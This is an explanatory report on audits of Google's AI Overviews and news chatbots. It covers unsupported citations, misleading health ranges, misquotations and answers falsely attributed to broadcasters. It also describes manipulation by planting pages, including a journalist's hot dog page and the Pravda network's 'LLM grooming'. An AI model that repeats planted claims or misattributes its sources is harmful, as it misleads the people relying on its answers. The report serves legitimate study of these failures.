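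The form of the questions may explain the difference between the two audits' results better than their subject does. Half of the questions in the health study were longer than 31 words, and few trending searches are nearly that long. Subject is a poor explanation because Xu and colleagues found the highest support, almost 95%, in health, although they had only 74 overviews on it.

Both of the earlier audits ended before Google updated its search models in May 2026, so the September figure is the most current of the three. It doesn't establish whether the newer models are better or worse, because the questions, the judge and the definition of support also changed. The Decoder mentions that Gemini 3.1 Pro hallucinated far less than Gemini 3 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, but those tests covered the model on its own, not the overviews. Repeating Oumi's searches with the same software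 would be a much better test.

### True answers without support

An answer can be true without being grounded, for example when the model states a fact from its training and Google's system attaches a page that never mentions it. In Oumi's audit, more than half of the overviews were correct but not fully grounded.

Some of the gap also comes from how Oumi defined its two measures. Oumi counted an overview as correct if it answered the question, whatever else it said, but as fully supported only if every claim had support. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes one case in which Google gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date of his death wrong. If the question asked only for his age, that overview would pass the accuracy test despite containing a false statement. The 91% is therefore the share of overviews that got the main point right, and the share with no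 false statements must be somewhat lower.

A linked source can also partly support a false answer. Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and Google answered 1987. The museum opened in May 1986. One of the three linked pages was a Wikipedia article that gave both years, so a reader who checked it could have found what seemed to be confirmation of the wrong date. In another case, Google said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the organization's website, which lists him among 165 inductees. A reader could have caught that error by opening the link.

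In Webb's figures, about two-thirds of the claims in correct overviews were supported, compared with about half of the claims in wrong ones. Support is therefore a weak sign that an answer is right. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between grounding and the accuracy of health answers, and overviews without citations were about as accurate as those with them. They suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from its training, that Google may look for citations after writing the answer, or that the cited pages may be out of date. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but comparing Gemini's answers with and without search would help.

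A reader who wants to check an unsupported claim has to find the evidence elsewhere. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the Miami Herald reprint, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The most widely repeated number from Oumi's audit is an extrapolation. The Times wrote that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on the 9% error rate and more than five trillion searches a year.

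Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour. Taking 9% of that gives 51 million errors, but this assumes that every search produces an overview. With the 42% activation rate that Agarwal and Sen measured among American desktop users, the calculation becomes:

571 million × 42% × 9% ≈ 22 million wrong overviews an hour

*Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion inaccurate answers a year, or about 26 million an hour. That is the result if exactly half of all searches bring up an overview.

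The activation rate is uncertain, especially outside the United States, but this uncertainty does not drastically change the result. The 18% from Pew's panel would give 9 million errors an hour, and the 13.7% from trending searches would give 7 million.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the 9% error rate applies to everything people type into Google. Oumi measured that rate on SimpleQA, a set of questions that OpenAI selected because its models had answered them incorrectly. SimpleQA also gives every question equal weight, whereas people may search Google for a popular question millions of times. If the overviews are right about the most common questions, the error rate per search could be far below the rate per question. It could also be higher if many searches concern disputed or fast-changing matters.

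If 42% of searches trigger an overview, Google shows about 240 million overviews an hour, and each percentage point of error adds 2.4 million wrong ones. The number of wrong overviews would fall below a million an hour only if the error rate were under 0.4%, so "millions an hour" is a reasonable guess even if ordinary searches are much easier than SimpleQA. "Tens of millions" would require an error rate of at least 4%, which nobody has shown for ordinary searches. Many of these errors would also be harmless, such as a museum's opening date that is off by a year.

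### Are the cited sites more or less credible?

Overviews draw on sources of very mixed quality. Oumi found that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources. Facebook accounted for 5% of citations when the answer was right and 7% when it was wrong, too small a difference to suggest that Facebook causes many of the errors. In the trending searches, the most cited sources were YouTube and Wikipedia, followed by Facebook and Instagram.

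Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite fewer highly credible sites and more low-credibility sites than Google's ordinary results do, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite.

Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news and information sources. They merged its medium and low grades into one "low credibility" group and found ratings for only about a fifth of the sites. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings. Reuters scores 1.0, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the other links on the first page.

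Xu and colleagues correctly argue that a continuous score is more precise than a few broad classes, but this probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement. When they repeated their comparison using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, the overviews still did better.

The difference in what each group counted as a search result probably matters more. Xu and colleagues included every link they captured from the first page, an average of 32 per search, and half of those led to social media, video sites and forums. Aral and colleagues counted ordinary results with a text snippet, and Google usually shows about ten of these. The searches also differed. Half of Xu and colleagues' trending queries concerned sport, which brings up many clips and posts, while two-thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions.

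Xu and colleagues' own data support this explanation. When they compared the overviews with only the top of the page, their result reversed:

| Search results included | Average score, sites cited in overviews | Average score, search results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

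Agnoli and colleagues also compared overviews with the first five results, scoring individual pages on six criteria, such as whether a qualified author or institution stands behind the text. The first five results did better on four criteria and about equally well on the other two, but the differences were small. The researchers chose five results because earlier research suggests that people seldom read further down. For people who stop there, an overview probably draws on slightly less credible sites than the links it displaces. It looks better only when compared with posts and videos further down the page, which few people would have opened.

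Searchers would also not have come across many of the cited sites without the overview. On average, 31.5% of the sites cited in an overview were among the first five results, 48.0% were among the first ten, and 29.8% did not appear anywhere on the first page. This last figure counts whole sites, so the share of individual pages missing from the first page must be at least as high. The absent sites were no worse than the cited sites that did appear. They scored an average of 0.757, compared with 0.724 for the others, and only 3.4% of the citations to them led to social media, video sites or forums, compared with 18.5% for the others.

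The cited sources also change from day to day. When the same query produced overviews on two different days, the set of cited pages was identical only 0.24% of the time. On average, about 16% of the pages cited in either overview appeared in both. The wording was identical 0.06% of the time. Someone who returns on another day to check a claim will usually find different text and a different set of links.

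## Health questions and the liver-test summaries

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading answers to health questions. Its best-known example was a search for the normal range for liver blood tests. The numbers in Google's answer were right for some patients, but the answer left out which patients those were.

### The answers that charities complained about

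The British Liver Trust (2026), a patient charity, says it noticed the liver answer in early 2025. That March, 70 British health organizations met online to discuss AI summaries. Their examples appear in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a report written with the charities Marie Curie and Macmillan Cancer Support. Google received the report in July 2025, according to the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information* also mentions the forum's work with the Guardian. Google therefore had the example about six months before the newspaper published it.

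The Guardian, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), described Google's AI answer to "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" as "masses of numbers, little context", with no allowance for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. The charities' report says the ranges were accurate only for adult men, and that three of the references came from the United States and one from India. British Liver Trust's *Where to start*, a guide for patients, describes a similar search whose answer was certain to be right only for men tested at one American hospital.

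Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so a blood test may be their only early warning. The charity feared that some of them would compare their results with Google's numbers, conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

Another overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK said that many patients need those foods to gain or keep weight, because they may otherwise be too weak for treatment. In Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the charity's Anna Jewell calls the advice "completely incorrect". A third overview listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer.

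### Right for somebody else

Laboratories usually set a normal range to cover about 95% of healthy people, so the British Liver Trust's *Getting your liver test results* tells patients that about 1 in 20 healthy people get a blood result outside it. The limits can differ between men and women, and between laboratories that use different equipment.

Suppose a laboratory's upper limit for a liver enzyme is 40 units for men and 30 for women, and an overview gives 40 without mentioning sex. A woman whose result is 36 would conclude it was normal, although the laboratory would mark it as high. The overview's number is accurate, and the hospital page it cites may well support it. Xu and colleagues' method would probably label the claim "clear".

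Even the correct range can falsely reassure people. Lab Tests Online UK's *Liver Blood Tests* explains that patients with serious liver disease can have normal results, and that conditions outside the liver can cause abnormal ones. Adding the patient's age and sex would fix only part of the answer, which would also have to say that a normal result does not rule out disease. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust complained that the overviews gave no such warning.

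The charities' report contains other answers that lost a condition, along with some that were simply false:

| Subject | What the overview stated | The charity's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy | The skin turns red | This describes the reaction on white skin |
| Mania | An episode lasts a week | A week is the minimum |
| Migraine | A list of medicines | Some are not available in Britain |
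| Baby sleep | The Lullaby Trust worked with the firm Purflo on a baby bed | It never did, and it could find no source for the claim |

Microsoft has the same problem as Google. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) describes a Copilot answer about heart attacks in women that listed some symptoms but left out cold sweats and sudden shortness of breath. A woman with only the omitted symptoms might decide she did not need an ambulance.

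### Google's reply and the removals

After the Guardian's first report, Google stopped showing overviews for the query about liver blood tests and for the same question about "liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both queries and got short excerpts from ordinary results. Slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range", still produced overviews, according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Google said it was reviewing those too.

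Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals. It said it works on broad improvements when overviews miss some context, and takes action under its policies where appropriate. It also said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and judged that much of the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by good websites. Google also told Gizmodo that it invests significantly in the quality of overviews, particularly on health, and that the vast majority are accurate.

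Google told Tom's Guide that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete and so hard to assess. It said its clinicians had used a US National Academy of Medicine framework for credible sources, and had concluded that the overviews linked to reputable sites and told people when to seek expert advice. Google also said the pancreatic cancer overview accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a patient organization. It argued that the right advice on fat depends on the patient, and that the overview gave details about different types of fatty food.

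Most of Google's reply could be true without answering the complaint about the liver tests. A range for men at one American hospital is "not inaccurate", and the hospital's website may be excellent. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Google's reply deals with the first two, but the British Liver Trust complained about the third.

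Google has a better argument on pancreatic cancer. The disease can make fat hard to digest, which may be why some medical pages advise patients to limit it. But doctors can often treat that problem with enzyme capsules, and if the right diet varies between patients, telling all of them to avoid fat is unsafe for those who are losing weight. Google's objection that the examples were partial is also fair if the missing text contained the exceptions. However, Google cuts off long overviews until the reader clicks "Show more", so many patients would also have seen only part of the answer.

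Neither side gave an error rate. Google published no figures to support "the vast majority", and the charities were looking for mistakes in their own fields, so their list can't show how common such mistakes are.

The removals suggest that Google blocked particular queries, though it has not confirmed this. Blocking individual queries protects few people, because patients can ask about a blood test in dozens of ways. Google would protect many more if every answer about test ranges advised readers to use the range printed on their own report. The charities asked Google to suspend AI summaries on health in Britain until it had resolved the problems. A suspension would also remove the useful answers. The excerpts that replaced the two liver overviews could mislead people in the same way if they left out whom the numbers applied to.

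### SourceCheckup

In 2025, Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automated method for checking the sources behind an AI's medical answers. It submits medical questions to a language model, collects the web pages the model cites, and checks whether they support the statements in the answer.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, across seven language models, the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of answers. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support. *MedCite* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which nearly half of the answers from GPT-4 with retrieval contained an unsupported claim.

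The highest of these figures have little bearing on search engines. *MedCite* points out that the study concentrated on models that supplied web addresses from memory, and models often invent addresses when they do that. GPT-4o with web search is closer to an AI Overview. Its figure was 30%, while roughly 43% of checkable statements lacked support in Agnoli and colleagues' audit of Google. The two studies used different questions and different judges, so we can't conclude from them that Google is worse.

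The same 2026 paper describes an experiment in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that uses retrieval. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. If Google's system works similarly, a link beside a medical claim is weak evidence that the claim came from that page.

### Pregnancy and baby care

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 questions about pregnancy and babies through Google on 8 and 9 April 2025. They started from real Bing queries and reworded some of them. Google showed both an overview and a featured snippet on 322 results pages, so the researchers could compare its two answers to the same question.

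The two answers conflicted on 32% of those pages. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright, for example about whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese, which can carry listeria and so cause a miscarriage. The numbers didn't match in 18.7% of the pairs, and in 57% of those for questions beginning with "when". A conflict doesn't show which answer was wrong. Two different ages or durations may both be right for different babies, but a parent who reads both answers can't tell which one applies.

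Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets advised readers to consult a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that no standard exists for which questions need this advice, and many probably don't. A general suggestion to see a doctor also would not have corrected the liver answer, since someone who thinks their result is normal has little reason to go.

In Google's favour, the audit found no statistically significant link between the tone of a question and the tone of the answer. The researchers asked 118 questions in neutral, positive and negative forms, for example whether something was "safe" or "unsafe". The p-value of 0.08 was close to the usual threshold, so a modest effect is still possible.

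They also found 157 overviews in the code of the results page that were hidden from users. About 16% of these had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones, and they conflicted with the featured snippet more often. Many contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google seems to generate some answers and then withhold the worse ones. This filter would have more trouble catching an answer that is relevant and well sourced but right for only half of its readers.

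### Answers marked against doctors' criteria

Agnoli and colleagues took their 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing language models. Doctors had written a separate marking scheme for each question. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the overviews, and in a sample of 3,000 judgements it agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another.

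score = points earned, minus penalties ÷ maximum positive points

The overviews scored 38% overall, with 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the statements were false. The overviews scored 32% on context awareness, which includes noticing when a question lacks information needed for a safe answer. The liver overview had the same weakness, because it answered without knowing whose blood test it was.

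Some of the omissions reflect the format. The marking schemes were designed for chatbot replies, which are usually longer, and an overview that included every caveat might be too long for most people to finish. The unusual length of the questions mattered less, because the main conclusions also held for the 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer.

Length doesn't explain the false or harmful statements. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named specific claims that an answer should avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them. One overview advised checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. If none of the overviews for the remaining questions made such claims, the share for the whole sample would be about 13%. Some of the claims were inaccurate but not dangerous, so the share of overviews that could injure someone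 must be lower.

Overviews did much better in emergencies. Of the overviews for 413 questions that called for a referral, 95% advised seeking care with appropriate urgency, and about 21 did not. Agnoli and colleagues want Google to withhold overviews, or just refer people to a doctor, when a question is too complex or risky. The emergency results are a reason to prefer a referral, because withholding the overview would also withhold correct advice to seek urgent help.

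### Whether ordinary search does better

Agnoli and colleagues marked only the overviews against the doctors' criteria, so their scores don't show whether people would have learned more from the ordinary links. Studies that do compare AI with search have reached different conclusions, and most of them tested chatbots.

In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google*, doctors compared answers for patients newly diagnosed with gynaecological cancers and rated GPT-4 above the Google sources on accuracy, completeness and references. Their main complaint about the Google sources was that the information was too general to apply to a patient's own diagnosis, stage or treatment. By contrast, *The Reliability Gap* found that traditional search engines provided better information than chatbots about rosacea, a skin condition.

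A larger audit in BMJ Open tested five chatbots with 50 questions each in February 2025. About half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. *When fluency outpaces provenance* cautions that the prompts were adversarial, so ordinary users would probably see fewer bad answers.

How the sources compare again depends on how far down the page people read. Social media and shopping sites made up 17% of the sources in the overviews Hu and colleagues studied and 35% of the ordinary links, counting only the most common sites. But in the later audit, the first five ordinary results did slightly better than the overviews' sources.

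AI probably has the biggest advantage when a patient supplies details that a general web page can't take into account. It is much less useful to someone who types only "normal range for liver blood tests", because the answer depends on details they haven't given.

### Documented and possible harm

The charities documented misleading answers and explained how each could injure someone. Such harm is plausible, but neither their report nor the news accounts of the Guardian's investigation identify a patient who missed an appointment or changed diet because of an overview.

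In the interviews for *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, roughly a third of participants commented on the overviews. Five said they skipped them, most of those who read them had doubts, and nobody reported ending their search there. People may search more carefully when a researcher is watching, so the interviews probably understate how many rely on the first answer.

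In a survey of pregnant women that Hu and colleagues cite, however, more than 80% said that online information had at least a medium influence on their decisions about pregnancy, while only 42% reported checking it with their doctors. The survey covered online information in general, so it shows how much a wrong answer could matter, but not that AI Overviews changed any decisions.

The Patient Information Forum cites a 2026 survey by the health technology company Philips in which seven in ten clinicians said they had corrected misinformation from AI. The figure does not separate search summaries from chatbots, and the corrected mistakes may have done no harm. About 10% of the organizations at the charities' meeting had seen fewer calls to their helplines. Some people who did not call may have found a good answer online, but others may have missed the chance to speak to someone who would have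 asked about their symptoms.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that public health institutions largely cannot see the harm from these answers, because no record exists outside the company's platform and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. Such harm would be especially hard to trace in liver disease. A patient who skipped an appointment might not learn of the illness for years, and by then neither the patient nor the doctor would be likely to connect it with a Google search.

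## News questions, misreported stories and planted claims

The right answer to a news question may change within hours, unlike the normal range for a liver test, which can stay the same for years. An article that was accurate last month can therefore mislead someone who asks today. Some people also have reasons to publish false news stories, and an assistant that searches the web may find and repeat them.

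Most research on these problems covers chatbots that can search the web, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and leaves out the AI Overviews on Google's results page. Both write from retrieved pages, so they can go wrong in the same ways, but the chatbots' error rates don't apply to AI Overviews.

### Early tests by the Tow Center

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar, of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested whether AI tools could identify where a news story came from. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), they gave ChatGPT 200 quotations from 20 publishers. It got 153 at least partly wrong and indicated only seven times that it couldn't answer accurately. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), they put 1,600 queries to eight tools, which together got more than 60% wrong. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok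 3.

Ordinary search did better at this task because, for the 2025 test, the researchers had picked excerpts that brought up the original article among Google's first three results. Few people paste a sentence into a chatbot and ask who published it, and neither test measured whether the tools reported the news correctly.

### The BBC and EBU study

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They based 30 shared questions on searches their audiences had made, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and did not choose them to be difficult.

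The broadcasters' 271 journalists then marked more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. The main percentages come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

For each answer, the journalists judged:

- whether the facts and direct quotations were accurate
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer separated opinion from fact
- whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed
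- whether it gave a non-expert enough context

They could record no issues, some issues or significant issues on each point. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%, and 14% lacked important context. The table below shows the rates of significant problems for each assistant, calculated from the EBU's counts. The facts column excludes misquotations, which the journalists marked separately.

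| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |

Because of poor sourcing, Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant problem, though it had the fewest with a significant factual error. In 42% of its answers it gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" and cited five sources, none of them from CBC.

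The test's design may have encouraged this. The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Someone who types only the question would not trigger this, so 76% probably overstates how often Gemini's ordinary answers had a serious problem. The other three assistants averaged about 34%.

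### What the assistants got wrong

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" to at least one broadcaster. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. Old training text probably explains part of the error, because for twelve years almost every page about the current pope named Francis.

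Retrieval can also bring up outdated news. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The article supported the claim but was almost 20 years old.

Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also changed union leader Sharon Graham's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. The meaning is close, but a reader would think Graham had used those words. Across the study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations had a significant problem with those quotations.

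Gemini also mistook satire for fact, as Google had with the article about eating rocks. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a comedy segment as fact. It linked to a video by the Telegraph, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

The assistants did worst on complicated or fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, as did 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. The figure was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combine articles from different dates, which can make the story as a whole wrong even when each figure matches its source.

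### How far the 45% can be trusted

The journalists who judged the answers worked for organizations that had a stake in the result. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one company over another, but they could still have judged all the assistants too harshly. As a safeguard, each broadcaster's project team checked every significant problem for clear evidence.

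A bias of this kind would affect ratings of context more than ratings of accuracy. Fair-minded journalists might disagree about how much context an answer needs, but whether Francis is still pope is a matter of fact. For a reader who mainly wants to know what happened, the 20% figure for significant inaccuracies is more informative than the 45% figure.

Like Oumi's audit, the study did not compare the answers with ordinary search results or news articles. The EBU acknowledges that all media organizations occasionally make such errors, but adds that they have procedures for correcting them.

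The results are also old for this technology. ChatGPT was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default by the time the study appeared. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of the answers it tested that had a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237 in about six months. The margin of error on that 14-point fall is about 8 points. The improvement is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the earlier round and free ones in the later round.

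The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026), which covers the EBU's July 2026 call for tighter rules on AI companies, still gives the figures from October 2025. It also reports that 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey now use chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

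Other groups have tested newer models. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90% combines three different faults, two of which depend heavily on the judges' standards. The 36% is not comparable with the EBU's 20%, which excludes minor errors and covers many subjects besides elections. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. The newer tests therefore give no sign that the problem has gone away, but they don't show how much it has shrunk.

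### One page about hot dogs

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain deliberately tried to trick the assistants, which the broadcasters had not done. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes how he put a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The whole effort took about 20 minutes, and answers from ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as a talented hot dog eater. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer also names AI Overviews among the tools that such a page can fool.

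The page had almost no competition. Gizmodo points out that Google's search trend data for the topic is a flat line, so there was little reason for anyone else to have written about it. This is a data void, like the question about eating rocks, except that Germain had filled it deliberately. (Hiding instructions in a page to make an assistant act against its user is a separate attack.)

The test shows that one page can change an assistant's answer when little else has been written on the subject, but not that it could do so for vaccines or a presidential election, where the assistant would find thousands of other pages. People do search for obscure things that matter to them, such as a small clinic or a new food supplement, and the seller may be the only one who has written about them at length. An answer based on the seller's page would be grounded, since its source supports it, so a reader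 would have to open the link and notice who owned the site to see that the claims came from the seller.

Ordinary search has the same weakness, since a search for journalists who eat hot dogs would presumably have brought up Germain's page too. But a list of links shows the reader one person's website, while an AI assistant repeats the claim in its own words. How much people trust the assistant's answer depends partly on how they treat citations.

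### The Pravda network

Governments can publish on a much larger scale. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues that the network's main audience is AI. The network's stories could reach an AI answer if a company includes them in the text it uses to train a model, or if an assistant finds them when it searches the web. Researchers call deliberate attempts to influence models in this way "LLM grooming".

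In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time. After a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, for example, Russian state media claimed that the attack had killed a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no such instructor, but several chatbots reported the pilot's death.

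Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, also cites a remark by John Mark Dougan, whom Sadeghi describes as a Kremlin propagandist. Dougan told a meeting in Moscow in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This is good evidence that some people want to influence AI this way, but propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their success.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reached a very different figure. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions, all based on false Kremlin claims, to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), four of which used the link to support a falsehood.

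All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from the 320 answers to ten of the 13 questions. These ten were narrower and closely matched particular Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. The other three questions concerned well-known claims that major news organizations had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site.

### Why the two results differ

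Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions meant to evade the chatbots' safety filters, and for counting some answers as failures even though they flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't check how much this affected its results. It also tested a wider range of chatbots, and some are much worse than others. Euronews (2025) reports that the French company Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims in 37% of NewsGuard's tests in both 2024 and 2025. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) tested chatbots with 100 claims on subjects prone to misinformation and also found differences between them. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o more often cited poor ones on sensitive topics.

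NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells AI companies corrections to false claims. The other study is limited by its small size, with 416 answers to only 13 questions, all in English.

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids because the Pravda sites appeared only for narrow questions. They argue that successful grooming would have made the sites turn up for all kinds of questions. This is good evidence about web search, because a citation normally shows which page the chatbot found, but weaker evidence about training, because a model could repeat a false claim it had learned in training without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini must have taken most of those claims from somewhere other than a cited Pravda page, but the study doesn't show whether that was its training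 data, another website or the question itself.

The two explanations also overlap. Sadeghi writes about data voids too, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create one on purpose. Inventing a pilot is an easy way to do this, because no honest reporter will have written about a person who does not exist. The disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Blocking the network would help a great deal if its millions of articles were the cause, but very little if other unreliable sites could fill the same gap.

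Even 5% is probably too high an estimate for ordinary news questions in English, because every question in that study was about a Kremlin falsehood. The problem may be worse in other languages. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Finnish, Danish and other languages with fewer reliable pages. NewsGuard found in 2026 that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English. Asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

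### Chatbots and search results in 2026

The most useful recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), covered four ordinary search engines as well as six chatbots. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, and put them to the chatbots and search engines in July 2026. Half of the questions were neutral, and the rest assumed that the story was true. For example, one asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

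The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that they failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). A page failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. This was generous to the search engines, since a reader might open a bad link on a page that passed. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may account for some of the 18 failures. The difference between the chatbots and the search engines is also only just larger than chance would easily produce.

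NPR's result fits better with the lower estimates from 2025. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* also fits better with those estimates. For this working paper, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others asked four models about 63 fabrications.

| Test | Material | Answers that repeated or did not challenge the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi, on NewsGuard's March 2025 audit | Pravda claims, ten chatbots | 33% |
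| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, four chatbots | 5% |
| Wack and others | 63 fabrications, four models | 3% |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 stories, six chatbots | 7% |

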